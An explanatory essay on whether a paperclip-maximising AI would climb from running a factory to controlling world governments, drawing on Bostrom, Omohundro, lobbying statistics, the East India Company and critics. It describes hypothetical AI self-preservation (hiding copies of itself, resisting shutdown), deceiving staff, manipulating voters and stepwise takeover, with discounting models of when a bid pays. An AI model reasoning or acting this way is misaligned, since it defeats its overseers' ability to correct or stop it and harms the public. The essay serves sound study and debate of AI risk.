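# Would an AI with an unlimited production target seek political control of Earth, and how far can such chains of reasoning be trusted?

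## What is the scenario, and what steps does it consist of?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment in which a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Pursuing that goal leads it to take over more and more of the world. Philosophers and AI researchers use the example to ask what a powerful machine would do with a harmless-sounding goal that has no upper limit. In one political version, the AI first makes its factory more efficient, then acquires more factories, then tries to change the laws that restrict production, and finally controls the world's governments.

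### Where the example comes from

The idea is older than the paperclip example. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The takeover would only be a means of getting materials for more computing power.

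The Riemann hypothesis is no longer an open problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is little evidence against Minsky's scenario, even though no AI took over the planet to find it, because the machine he imagined had the proof as its only goal and could use any means to get it.

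The paperclip example dates from March 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, mentioned it in passing on a mailing list. A few months later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used it to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be quite arbitrary, and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. He then used it to illustrate a design error, in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in specifying the goal and the machine sets about converting Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

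The political scenario follows Bostrom's version, in which somebody gives the AI a production target and the AI adopts it. The scenario assumes that someone could build an AI with so clean a goal, which is open to question. Yudkowsky had a different failure in mind, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place. In his version, the designers give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks random to a human.

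Bostrom returned to the example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes it as a failure in which an AI redirects most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense, and gives Minsky's machine and the paperclip maker as examples.

The version closest to the factory story is in Bostrom's interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). An AI runs a paperclip factory. It is dumb at first, but as it gets smarter it runs the factory better, and the owner is pleased and wants more of the same. Once it is smart enough, it realises there are other ways to get even more paperclips, which might involve "taking control away from humans". Bostrom called this a cartoon example, a stand-in for a wide class of failures, and said that almost any other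 goal would do in place of paperclips. The worry is about a machine that is very good at pursuing an objective that differs from what people want, not about hatred or rebellion.

The AI doesn't lobby a legislature in any of these versions, or in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 magazine-style account on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In that account, the machine collects clips, improves its own algorithm, buys clips, steals them, and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a factory. The political steps are an addition to the scenario and need a separate argument.

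### Goals, and the agents that pursue them

A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake, in this scenario the number of units produced. An instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps achieve the final goal. For example, the factory AI seeks steel wire only because paperclips are made from it, and would switch to a better material if it found one.

Readers often ask why a brilliant machine would keep such a stupid goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom answers with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and having that skill does not give a machine any particular goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how hard they would be to build.

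A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value by its own goal. An action's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A satisficer stops looking once it finds an option that is good enough. Herbert Simon introduced this idea to describe how people decide. If the owner asks for 5 per cent more output, a satisficing factory AI adopts the first scheme that delivers it and stops there.

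The target in the scenario is unbounded, meaning that more is always better and there is no amount at which the agent is done. This is weaker than it may sound, because "more is always better" does not entail that value grows without limit in the mathematical sense. Take two factory AIs:

- For the first, the value of *n* paperclips is simply *n*. Value grows without limit. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the agent in this way, with value proportional to the number of clips times the seconds that each clip lasts.
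- For the second, the value of *n* paperclips is *n* / (*n* + 1,000,000). Every extra clip still adds something, but the total never reaches 1.

Both AIs have an unbounded target and would rather have a billion clips than a million, but they treat gambles differently. Suppose each can choose between a million clips for certain and a 1 per cent chance of a billion, with nothing if the gamble fails. The first AI compares expected values of 1,000,000 and 10,000,000, so it gambles. The second compares expected values of 0.5 and about 0.01, so it takes the certain million. A bid for political control that might end in the AI's destruction is roughly this kind of gamble, so it matters a good deal which kind of AI the scenario involves.

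Capping the target does not turn a maximiser into a satisficer. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all meet the specification. Each check adds less expected value than the last. But if checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about, and no other action has a higher expected value, the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks. It would stop if it had a rule for when to stop checking, or if checking had a downside that outweighed the tiny gain.

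### The claim of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and strong case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain drives, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

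Omohundro's favourite example is a chess robot. In a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that the robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will give a very low score to any action that lets people switch it off, and will act to prevent that. It will also seek more space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds money, which the robot could use to buy chess books and hire tutors.

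Bostrom's 2012 statement is more guarded. He argues that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many kinds of situation, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

The two lists overlap heavily:

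| Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Protecting its goals from change, and its measure of success from corruption | Goal-content integrity (keeping its present final goals) |
| Understanding and improving itself | Cognitive enhancement |
| Using resources efficiently | Technological perfection |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition |
| Making its goals explicit and acting as a rational economic agent | no separate entry |

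Neither list includes political control. Bostrom does discuss a "singleton", a superintelligence without serious rivals that can therefore "determine global policy unilaterally", but he takes its control of the world as a premise and asks which technologies it would develop and how far it would go in acquiring resources. *Convergent instrumental strategies*, a far longer list on Arbital, an explanatory website on AI risk, includes building general-purpose factories, defending resources, preventing competitors from arising, avoiding shutdown, and manipulating people who have power over the AI or over the world. The last item would cover officials, but the list does not name governments.

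So anyone who argues that an AI would seek political control has to derive that goal from the others on these lists. The most likely starting points are resource acquisition, since states decide who may use land, ore and electricity, and self-preservation, since states can order a machine switched off. Either derivation needs facts about the world that the general claim does not contain. Bostrom holds that one can predict that the agent will pursue the convergent goals, but "not the specific actions" by which it does so. Bostrom also allows that the goals may weaken or vanish in some circumstances. An agent that has no easy way to expand, or that competes with others of similar power, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort.

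### The six steps

Written out for a factory AI, the political version has six steps.

1. **Improve the plant.** The AI reschedules the machines and cuts waste, and the same building turns out more paperclips.
2. **Acquire more plants and inputs.** It buys a competitor's idle factory and signs a ten-year contract for steel wire.
3. **Guard against being stopped.** It keeps copies of its software on servers that the owner does not know about.
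4. **Influence particular rules.** It pays lobbyists to get a limit on night-time production lifted in one district.
5. **Hold decisive influence over one government.** In one country, ministers no longer adopt an energy, land or trade policy that the AI opposes.
6. **Control all governments.** No state on Earth can refuse its demands for ore, power or land.

Political influence is the ability to change particular public decisions. Step 4 is a modest case of it, and step 5 is the strongest. Political control is the ability to settle public decisions despite opposition. If an AI's hold on a state at step 5 survives determined resistance, it has political control of that one state, and at step 6 it has political control of Earth.

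The steps differ greatly in size. Companies take steps 1, 2 and 4 every day, mostly within the law. In step 3, the AI begins to act against the people who are supposed to be in charge of it. No human government has ever gone from step 5 to step 6.

The steps do not all have to happen, or happen in this order. The superintelligence Bostrom described in 2003 can kill all other agents, persuade them or block their interference, and an AI that can kill them all might not need to control governments. Seeking political control makes sense for an AI that can influence governments but still needs them.

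The scenario is a chain argument, which reaches its conclusion through a series of steps, each of which is supposed to make the next likely. Its strength depends on how well each step supports the next, and the early steps are a poor guide to the later ones. For example, evidence that an AI will tune its machines (step 1) is hardly evidence that it will try to run a country.

### A complete plan, or one action at a time

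The AI might get from step 1 to step 6 in either of two ways. It might have the complete plan from the start, and buy its first extra factory partly because the profits will one day pay for lobbyists. Or it might be a stepwise agent, which chooses the best next action at each point without fixing a complete plan in advance. Such an AI buys the factory because that is its best option at the time. Months later it reaches a production limit, compares its options again, and finds that lobbying is now the best one.

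The standard definitions fit the stepwise picture, since neither requires the agent to have a master plan. Yudkowsky's maximiser takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and Bostrom wrote in 2003 that an agent evaluates its options "at each point in time" by the goals it then holds.

A stepwise agent can still plan far ahead. A chess program picks one move at a time and reconsiders after every reply, yet it may look twenty moves ahead each time. An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it counts the results of an action. A stepwise agent's horizon can be long or short, with very different consequences for politics. A stepwise AI might reach step 6 without ever aiming for it, because each position it was in made the next move attractive. It might also stop permanently at step 2, if no political move ever looked better than building one more factory.

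### Useful, sought, obtained

The sentence "the AI would take over the government" packs three claims together, and each needs different evidence.

One step is the claim that political control would be useful to the AI, meaning it would raise the number of units the AI can expect to make. Whether it would is an empirical question about what governments control and how much that control limits production.

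Another step is that the AI would seek control, which doesn't follow merely from control being useful. Bostrom's definition connects being useful to being pursued only with the word "implying", and later mathematical work on power has tried to make that inference exact. Omohundro's qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" allows that a designer could stop an AI from pursuing something useful to it. Arbital counts a strategy as convergent only if no other strategy yields more paperclips. By that test, even an AI that no designer had restrained could find political control useful and still not seek it, because obeying the rules, moving the plant abroad or paying for a permit might yield more.

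The last claim is that the AI would get control, which depends on its abilities and on who opposes it. Bostrom's 2014 book lists abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take over the world. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* gives these as improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom measures them against the abilities of the other agents around, so the same AI might succeed in a world of unprepared humans but fail in one full of rival AIs. An AI could also gain power without seeking it, if a government that finds its advice reliable hands over one decision after another.

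## Why would a producer of goods want to influence governments?

Political influence is useful to a producer when a law is a binding constraint, meaning that it holds output below the level the producer could otherwise reach. Most laws don't constrain most factories in this way most of the time, so an argument that a producer would go from running factories to influencing policy has to begin with a law that does.

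### A plant with a licence

Suppose the factory AI runs a plant that can make 1,000,000 paperclips a day, but its licence limits it to 600,000. More machines would not increase output, but each clip added to the daily limit would increase it by one, until the limit reaches 1,000,000. Raising the limit that far would yield an extra 146 million clips a year. Economists call the gain from loosening a limit by one unit its shadow price, which here is 1 for the licence and 0 for the machines.

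If the licence were for 1,200,000 clips a day, a larger one would not increase output, and the AI would do better to buy machines. But once it had enough machines to make that many, the licence would limit its output. An AI with an unbounded target keeps expanding as long as this increases output, so it will eventually reach any fixed legal limit unless a shortage of wire or power stops it first.

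The strongest case for political ambition builds on this. Governments also make rules about land, mining, pollution, electricity, tariffs and mergers, and an AI that kept growing would meet one of these limits after another. It would have to pay for each exemption separately, and the next government could revoke it. A lasting hold over the government would settle all the rules together, including future ones. By this reasoning, step 5 (decisive influence over one government) is worth about as much as all the separate rule changes combined.

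Influence could therefore be useful, but it may not be the best option. The AI could also comply with the limit, or avoid it by moving or cheating. The table compares these options over 1,000 days, using invented figures and assuming that the AI picks only one.

| Response | What happens | Paperclips in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The plant makes 600,000 clips a day. | 600 million |
| Move | The idle machines go to a district with no limit and start work after 250 days. The move costs as much as 50 million clips. | 850 million |
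| Evade | The plant secretly runs at full capacity. Inspectors find out after 100 days and close it. | 100 million |
| Change the rule | A 100-day campaign costs as much as 10 million clips and has an even chance of lifting the limit. | 770 million on average |

On these figures, the AI would move its idle machines rather than lobby to change the law. Lobbying would become the better option if its chance of success rose above about 72 per cent, or if every other district had the same limit. Politics looks most attractive when a limit applies worldwide, because the AI then has nowhere to move its machines. Seizing the government would be another option to add to the table, and its value would depend heavily on what happened to the AI if the attempt failed.

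### The steel plant and the off switch

Another version of the story involves no licence. An AI at a steel plant is told to make more steel, and it optimises very hard for that. It understands that people want far less steel than it intends to make. But nobody designed it to care about what people want, so it treats this as just another fact about its surroundings, like the melting point of iron. It works out that people will switch it off as soon as they understand the plan, and that it will make more steel if they can't. So it hides copies of itself on other computers, persuades the staff that output will stay modest and, in the extreme version, kills everyone.

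Here the AI's motive is to avoid being switched off. It goes straight from improving the plant to guarding against being stopped (step 3), and it doesn't need a lobbyist or a change in the law to do so. Allies in government would be of some use to it because states can order a shutdown, but a political campaign also attracts attention, which an AI with hidden copies needs to avoid.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this reasoning much further in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that hires people who don't know about each other for small, unsuspicious tasks, until it has supply chains and factories that it fully controls. The factories might copy themselves across the floor of shallow seas and run on geothermal power. Until humans can no longer interfere, the AI hides any evidence that might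 lead a state to step in. It also prefers plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions.

Lobbying doesn't fit that preference well, because legislators still make the decision. An AI this capable would have more reason to bypass governments than to run them, so political control is only one of several means it could use. Yudkowsky and Soares present their list as an exercise in taking the AI's perspective, and it isn't evidence that anyone could build and hide an industry on that scale. A less capable AI would have to buy wire, rent land and draw power from the public grid, perhaps for many years. During that time, it would have the same reasons to care about policy as the plant with the licence.

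### Would anyone build such a producer?

Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technology and progress, thinks the argument depends on a kind of AI that nobody has reason to build. He accepts that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, but he doesn't think it follows that every plan for fetching coffee must include personal security, let alone world domination. He can see a harmless goal leading to dangerous power-seeking only through extreme optimisation, in which a system pursues every improvement, however tiny.

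One of Crawford's examples comes from Arbital and involves an AI whose only goal is to keep a button pressed. For any plan that is almost certain to work, there is another that is very slightly more certain and uses up the mass and energy of one more star. Crawford points out that this would be a terrible return on investment, and that people have an economic incentive to build systems that understand this. A real paperclip factory would be run for profit, and its owners would not want to flood the market.

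Crawford's objection applies to an owner who wants profit, but not to an AI whose goal counts every clip made, sold or unsold. In the licence example, suppose customers will buy only 500,000 clips a day at a price that covers their cost. The owner would then waste money by lobbying to raise the licensed limit of 600,000, but that limit would still restrict the AI's production. Crawford is therefore disputing the goal that the scenario gives the AI more than what the AI would do with it. He advises against giving any sufficiently advanced AI "an unbounded, expansive goal".

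Giving the AI a profit goal instead of a clip target would not remove its interest in politics either. Demand limits how many paperclips are worth making, but profit has no natural limit, and an AI that had met the demand for clips could start making staples. It could also profit from a tariff on foreign clips or a safety standard that its competitors can't meet.

Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only 32 paperclips is the usual argument against thinking that a small target is safe. The AI keeps checking its count and acquires more resources to do so. But Bostrom adds the condition that the extra resources have no relevant downside for the AI. Suppose the AI begins with a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, each check cuts that chance to a tenth, and success is worth 1. The first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If the AI loses 0.0001 of value with every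 check, it stops after two.

So Crawford's point about return on investment defeats the 32-paperclip example whenever the AI's own calculation includes the cost. But an investor counts only the costs it bears. The AI would not count electricity it can take from a neighbour without paying, or harm to people its goal leaves out, unless someone correctly built those into the goal.

Critics of Crawford's essay doubt that designers can do this reliably. They agree that nobody profits from an AI that seizes power, but argue that an AI that has aims for the future and finds inventive ways to achieve them would be very profitable, since only such an AI could found a company or run a research programme by itself. If designers can't yet set its motives precisely, it may end up with aims that nobody intended, including ones that look absurd to a human. This seems a stronger reply than the 32 paperclips,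 because it doesn't assume that anyone wants an extreme optimiser.

Another reply is that even an AI built to avoid extremes might create one that doesn't. Armstrong (2011) gave an early version of this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer has a target of an expected 9 paperclips, which it meets once it is 90 per cent sure of having made 10. If it could modify itself, it might turn itself into a maximiser.

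A more everyday version involves a "lazy" AI, which incurs a small penalty for every thought and action. Its goal is to have 32 paperclips in a bin, and it won't build a fortress around the bin because that is too much work. But it could do much less work by renting a server and running a copy of its own program without the laziness, and the copy would then put unlimited effort into the goal.

Crawford knew of this argument and dismissed it as "piling speculation on top of speculation". That dismissal is a little hasty, since people often take a small step now that commits them to great effort later. Still, the argument shows only that the lazy AI could build the copy. For a satisficer, leaving the bin alone may well be good enough. Building a tireless helper is also risky, because the first AI then has to control the second, which is the same problem its owner had with the first.

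Some researchers are trying to design agents that don't maximise anything. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes algorithms designed to make the expected value of some quantity equal a set target. An AI that aimed for an expected output of 600,000 clips a day would have no use for a licence to make more, though it might still have a reason to oppose a limit of 500,000.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) defends the broader objection. It argues that the case for expecting AI to disempower humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough.

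### What companies spend on politics

Companies with growth targets are the closest thing to the factory AI that we can observe today, and they do try to change rules. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) describes how the energy company Entergy, seeking approval for a power plant in New Orleans, paid $55,000 through consultants to hire actors, who spoke at two city council meetings. This helped to win approval, but the council fined Entergy $5 million when the story came out. In 2012, Michigan voted on a rule that would have required utilities to generate a quarter of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. A majority of voters favoured the rule two months before the vote, but it lost by 62 per cent to 38 after a campaign against it financed largely by two utilities.

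Companies spend surprisingly little on politics, given how much government money is at stake. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1972, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that it was still a puzzle. In 2000, defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the US government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. Crop producers and processors gave $3.3 million in a year when farm loans and price supports came to $22.1 billion. By one estimate, $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 secured more than $5 billion over five years.

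Companies gave less than we would expect if they could buy policy at such prices. Forty per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had no political action committee (PAC), which collects donations from a company's staff and passes them to candidates. Only 4 per cent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that donations have little influence on how legislators vote. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of how PAC donations affect votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, the donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's side. In their own analysis of House of Representatives votes from 1978 to 1994, the effect disappeared when they compared each member's votes only with that member's votes at other times. Legislators followed their own beliefs,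 their party and their voters. Most campaign money came from individuals in small amounts, so politicians could do without company donations.

Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying in 1997–98 as on PAC contributions, and a study of votes can miss how lobbyists change the details of a bill. Bombardini and Trebbi therefore tried to count every form of political influence they could measure for 716 large US companies in 2015–16: campaign contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charity, the value to politicians of employees' votes, and the value of hiring former officials. The total averaged only about 0.05 per cent of revenue, whereas large companies typically spend 5 to 10 per cent of revenue on research or on marketing.

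The car industry shows the same pattern. It spent $70 million on lobbying in 2019, when the US market for new vehicles was worth nearly half a trillion dollars (Lerner 2020, *Informational lobbying*). Lerner considers the evidence on lobbying considerably worse than the evidence in other areas of social science, and is only 60 per cent confident that the side with more lobbying is slightly more likely to win.

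These small sums may mean that influence is so weak that spending more on it would be a waste, and the factory AI should buy machines instead. Or they may mean that a company can get what it wants for little money, so the AI could get its licence changed very cheaply. Each is probably true in some cases. Votes on large public questions seem hard to buy, while a narrow benefit that few voters notice may be cheap. Bombardini and Trebbi cite research in which a company that hired a regulator from a US federal agency nearly doubled the value of its contracts with that agency in the following year. They also point out that spending records can't show threats, because a company spends nothing when a politician gives way for fear that it might fund an opponent.

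The industries that lobby most are roughly the ones you would expect from the licence example. Total US spending on lobbying passed $4 billion in 2023, and heavily regulated industries spent the most, with drugs and health products first at $384 million. Even for them, lobbying competes with other ways to grow. *Lobbying, Innovation and Aggregate Productivity* (Dad and Nguyen, 2024) models companies that choose how much to spend on lobbying and research. Lobbying can raise the returns to research or replace it, and theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger.

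This evidence concerns step 4, influence over particular rules. It gives very little support to the idea that producers who lobby go on to seek control of the state.

### A company that went on to govern

The British East India Company, a private trading firm with a monopoly of British trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, ended up ruling a large territory. By 1833 it controlled 500,000 square miles of India, where 93.7 million people paid it nearly £23 million a year in taxes. The historian H. V. Bowen writes in *The Business of Empire* that no other commercial body has ever extended its reach so far.

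The British East India Company started with a few coastal trading posts, and most people in the company did not want territory. Macmillan's *From the British East India Company to the British Empire in India* describes how people from the countryside took refuge in these fortified trading posts (known as "factories") when warlords or uprisings threatened, and how the posts slowly acquired political authority over the land around them.

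As the Mughal Empire weakened from the 1730s, the competing British and French companies backed rival local rulers, and their military costs soared. The historian John Shovlin recounts in *‘No more victories! No more conquests!’* how Joseph Dupleix, the French governor of Pondicherry, warned his superiors that trade could no longer cover the company's expenses. The company would need to collect taxes, and therefore to have subjects. Directors on both sides doubted that an empire would be profitable, but neither side could accept the other having one. They negotiated for nearly two years, and their governors in India signed a provisional treaty, but a wider war between Britain and France broke out before they reached a final settlement.

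The British company lost Calcutta to the ruler of Bengal in 1756, then defeated him at Plassey the next year. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, worth an estimated £2 million to £4 million a year. The money paid for a bigger army, and more wars followed. Head office kept objecting, and in 1767 the company's secretary told the House of Commons, "We don't want conquest and power."

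An unrestrained AI might take a similar path, since the company's main reasons for expanding were security, revenue and the danger from a rival. A limit on output had little to do with its expansion. But expanding proved a poor way to make money, and the British government had to rescue the company in 1773 and again in 1783. In 1793 the minister Henry Dundas said, "They prospered while they were merchants, and they have never prospered since". Meanwhile, Parliament increased its control over the company through a series of acts and took away its trade monopolies. By the time the company's rule ended in 1858, it had long been an arm of the British state.

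### How an AI would differ from a company

Some of the differences would make politics harder for an AI. The largest item in Bombardini and Trebbi's measure is the value of employees' votes, ahead of lobbying. They give the example of Wal-Mart, which contributes very little to members of Congress from its home state of Arkansas because so many voters there already depend on the company. A fully automated factory would have hardly any employees, so it would lack this source of influence, though its AI might find other ways to win over voters.

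Other differences would make politics more attractive to the AI. When one company lobbies for a rule that helps a whole industry, its competitors benefit without paying, so each company lobbies less than would be best for the industry. An AI that had bought up its competitors at step 2 would keep the whole benefit. It would also measure success in clips, so a policy that ruined the market could still be worth having if it led to more clips.

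A company's employees also affect what it does. Ambitious employees of the East India Company in India pushed it into wars that its directors opposed. An AI that did the work with copies of itself might not have that problem, if the copies all shared its goal. But it would also have no employees who could refuse an illegal order or report it to the police.

The biggest difference between modern companies and an AI with an unlimited production target is their strength relative to governments. Nearly all companies that lobby today deal with governments that can fine them, break them up or imprison their managers. Their behaviour is good evidence about producers that would lose an open fight with the state, but a poor guide to an AI that expected to win.

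## Does choosing one step at a time lead to political control?

An agent that chooses one step at a time can gain political control without having planned to, but only if it gives enough weight to the distant future and its earlier steps make control easier to gain. Most disagreement about the scenario is about whether earlier steps would have that effect.

### How far ahead the agent counts

Political action usually uses resources now and brings gains later, so a stepwise agent's choice depends on how much weight it gives to later output. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of output once for each period of delay. If δ is 0.9, then 100 paperclips in the next period count as 90 now, and 100 in the period after that count as 81.

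A gain of *g* in every later period is then worth *g* × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals *g* × δ / (1 − δ). An action that loses *C* now is worth taking if this sum is greater than *C*, which happens exactly when δ is greater than *C* / (*C* + *g*).

Suppose lobbying reduces the factory AI's output by 30 units now and raises it by 10 in every later period. Lobbying increases total discounted output only if δ is above 30/40, or 0.75. A bid for control of the government reduces output by 1,000 units now and has a 20 per cent chance of raising it by 100 in every later period, an expected gain of 20 per period. The bid increases expected total discounted output only if δ is above 1,000/1,020, or about 0.98. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would therefore lobby but never try to take over.

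The cost of a bid can change along the way. If earlier steps bring the AI allies, money and information that cut the cost to 400, the threshold falls to about 0.95. If opponents notice, organise and raise the cost to 3,000, the threshold is about 0.993.

| The AI's δ | Lobby? | Bid for control at a cost of 400? | At 1,000? | At 3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no | no | no | no |
| 0.9 | yes | no | no | no |
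| 0.96 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.99 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.995 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The AI with a δ of 0.96 at first rejects a bid for control, because it would have to give up 1,000 for an expected gain of 480. It lobbies instead, because lobbying yields a net gain by itself. If a few steps like that reduce what it must give up to 400, the same calculation favours a bid, even though its goal and discount factor haven't changed.

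An AI could bid for control even if it discounted the future as much as an ordinary business does. A company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a yearly δ of about 0.91, or a monthly δ of about 0.992. If the periods in the example are months, that δ is high enough for a bid at 1,000, but not at 3,000. The example leaves out what happens to the AI if the bid fails, and any further loss would raise the thresholds.

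A designer could therefore try to keep an AI out of politics by making it short-sighted. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) suggests shortening planning horizons to reduce an AI's need to acquire resources and preserve itself. But an AI with a δ of 0.7 turns down any investment that costs more than about 2.3 times what it brings in per period, which rules out most new factories as well as most lobbying. The AI would have no reason to undo this change, however. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) shows that a formally defined kind of agent will not choose to change its own discounting, because it judges the change by the discounting it already has.

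### Hanania's case that the AI would get stuck

Richard Hanania (2023), in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, doubts that an AI could get from a factory to ruling the world by any route. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) Hanania has a background in political science and writes about politics, but he calls himself a complete novice on AI and says he has low confidence in the essay.

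He begins by making fun of an AI that has a complete plan. The AI decides to take over California politics first, then the federal government, then the world. It manipulates a woman's Instagram feed until she is obsessed with subsidies for paperclips, and sends her a fake party invitation so that she will meet and win over the governor. It then needs the rural states, which have disproportionate power in the Senate. It has read that Appalachia distrusts outsiders but likes Donald Trump, so it builds a giant Trump hologram to instruct the voters. Once it controls Washington, it threatens everyone else with nuclear weapons.

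The joke raises the question of how the AI could know that such a plan would work. A computer can master chess or Go by playing huge numbers of practice games against itself, because a simulated game is identical to a real one. A simulation of world politics would have to be tested against the real world, and Hanania argues that this would require the control that the AI is trying to get. Social systems also become complicated faster than they grow. Doubling a party from three people to six, for example, increases the number of pairs from three to fifteen.

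Hanania then considers the stepwise agent, an AI with no such plan. It begins by manipulating people just enough to avoid being turned off. It gains control of the company that built it, and the company adds to its power when opportunities come up. The AI is patient, and at each decision it outwits whoever stands in its way.

Hanania answers that each step is harder than the last. An AI that can fool a few engineers may not be able to take over a state, and one that can take over a state may not be able to take over the world, so at some point it may face an opponent it can't beat. Going slowly also gives people time to adjust and other AIs time to appear, including some built specifically to deal with the first one. He concludes that a really intelligent AI would foresee this and settle for making its company more efficient, as its owners intended.

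This argument rests on a more general claim, that intelligence has sharply diminishing returns. Extra intelligence adds nothing on very easy problems, such as understanding that 5 × 5 = 25, and very little on very hard ones. Hanania thinks somebody with an IQ of 120 would have more sensible ideas than somebody with an IQ of 80 about how the US could bring democracy to China, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would help any further. He writes that no amount of intelligence would get Xi Jinping to resign and make it his dream to play American football for Kansas City.

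### Whether each step pays for the next

A natural reply is that each step leaves the AI stronger for the next. An AI that controls a company can use its money, data and lawyers to gain control of a government, and an AI that controls a government has an army to use against other countries. The East India Company, for example, used Bengal's revenues to pay for the larger army that fought its next wars. If opposition doubles at each step while the AI's resources triple, the AI faces more opposition each time but can overcome it more easily.

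But the same company is also evidence for Hanania's view, because its growth attracted the attention of the more powerful British Parliament, which gradually took control of it.

So Hanania has to show that opposition at some step grows faster than the AI's strength, not just that the steps get harder. He also has to show that this happens before the AI has done great harm, since losing even one large country would be a catastrophe. Anyone defending the scenario has to show that the AI's strength stays ahead of the opposition at every step, because a single step at which opponents outgrow the AI stops it. The last step looks especially hard, since every remaining state then has a reason to join the others. Nobody has measured either growth rate for an AI, and the argument about which is larger rests on historical analogies.

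Hanania's argument also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Even if he is right that world control is out of reach, that gives an AI no reason to turn down a step that is worthwhile by itself, as lobbying was in the example for any δ above 0.75. An AI that considers only the next step ignores difficulties five steps later, and one that foresees them can still stop before it reaches them. His argument therefore implies that the AI would get stuck somewhere around step 4 or 5, not that it would stay in its factory. The exception is an AI that expects its early steps to alarm people who could shut it down.

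The claim about intelligence seems right for tasks that somebody sets in advance, like persuading one particular leader to resign. But an AI on its way to power can choose its tasks, and it needs only one route that works. A reader of the essay made the related point that Hanania imagines the AI manipulating people as a clever human would, when it might instead invent technology that lets it prevail by force. An AI may also have advantages besides intelligence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years of training, whereas an AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing and can work without a break. Even an AI no more persuasive than a good lobbyist could lobby every member of a legislature at once.

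### When no one plans to take control

Some writers think humans could lose control of their governments even if no AI ever tried to take it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, makes a version of this argument involving many companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

In his story, several technology companies sell software that helps managers run a business. It works so well that managers let it do nearly all of their job, and companies that don't do this fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Within a few years they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Each company's objective is roughly to maximise production in its industry, but the exact objective is a mass of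 trained parameters that nobody can interpret.

The companies sell people many goods very cheaply, which makes them hard to sue under antitrust law, because such cases depend on showing that consumers are worse off. In one variant, some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules too or decline. By the time people ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the end, the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but machines don't.

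Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, it makes little difference whether the software replaces managers or engineers first, because competition to produce pushes events in the same direction either way. Making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, would not stop the process.

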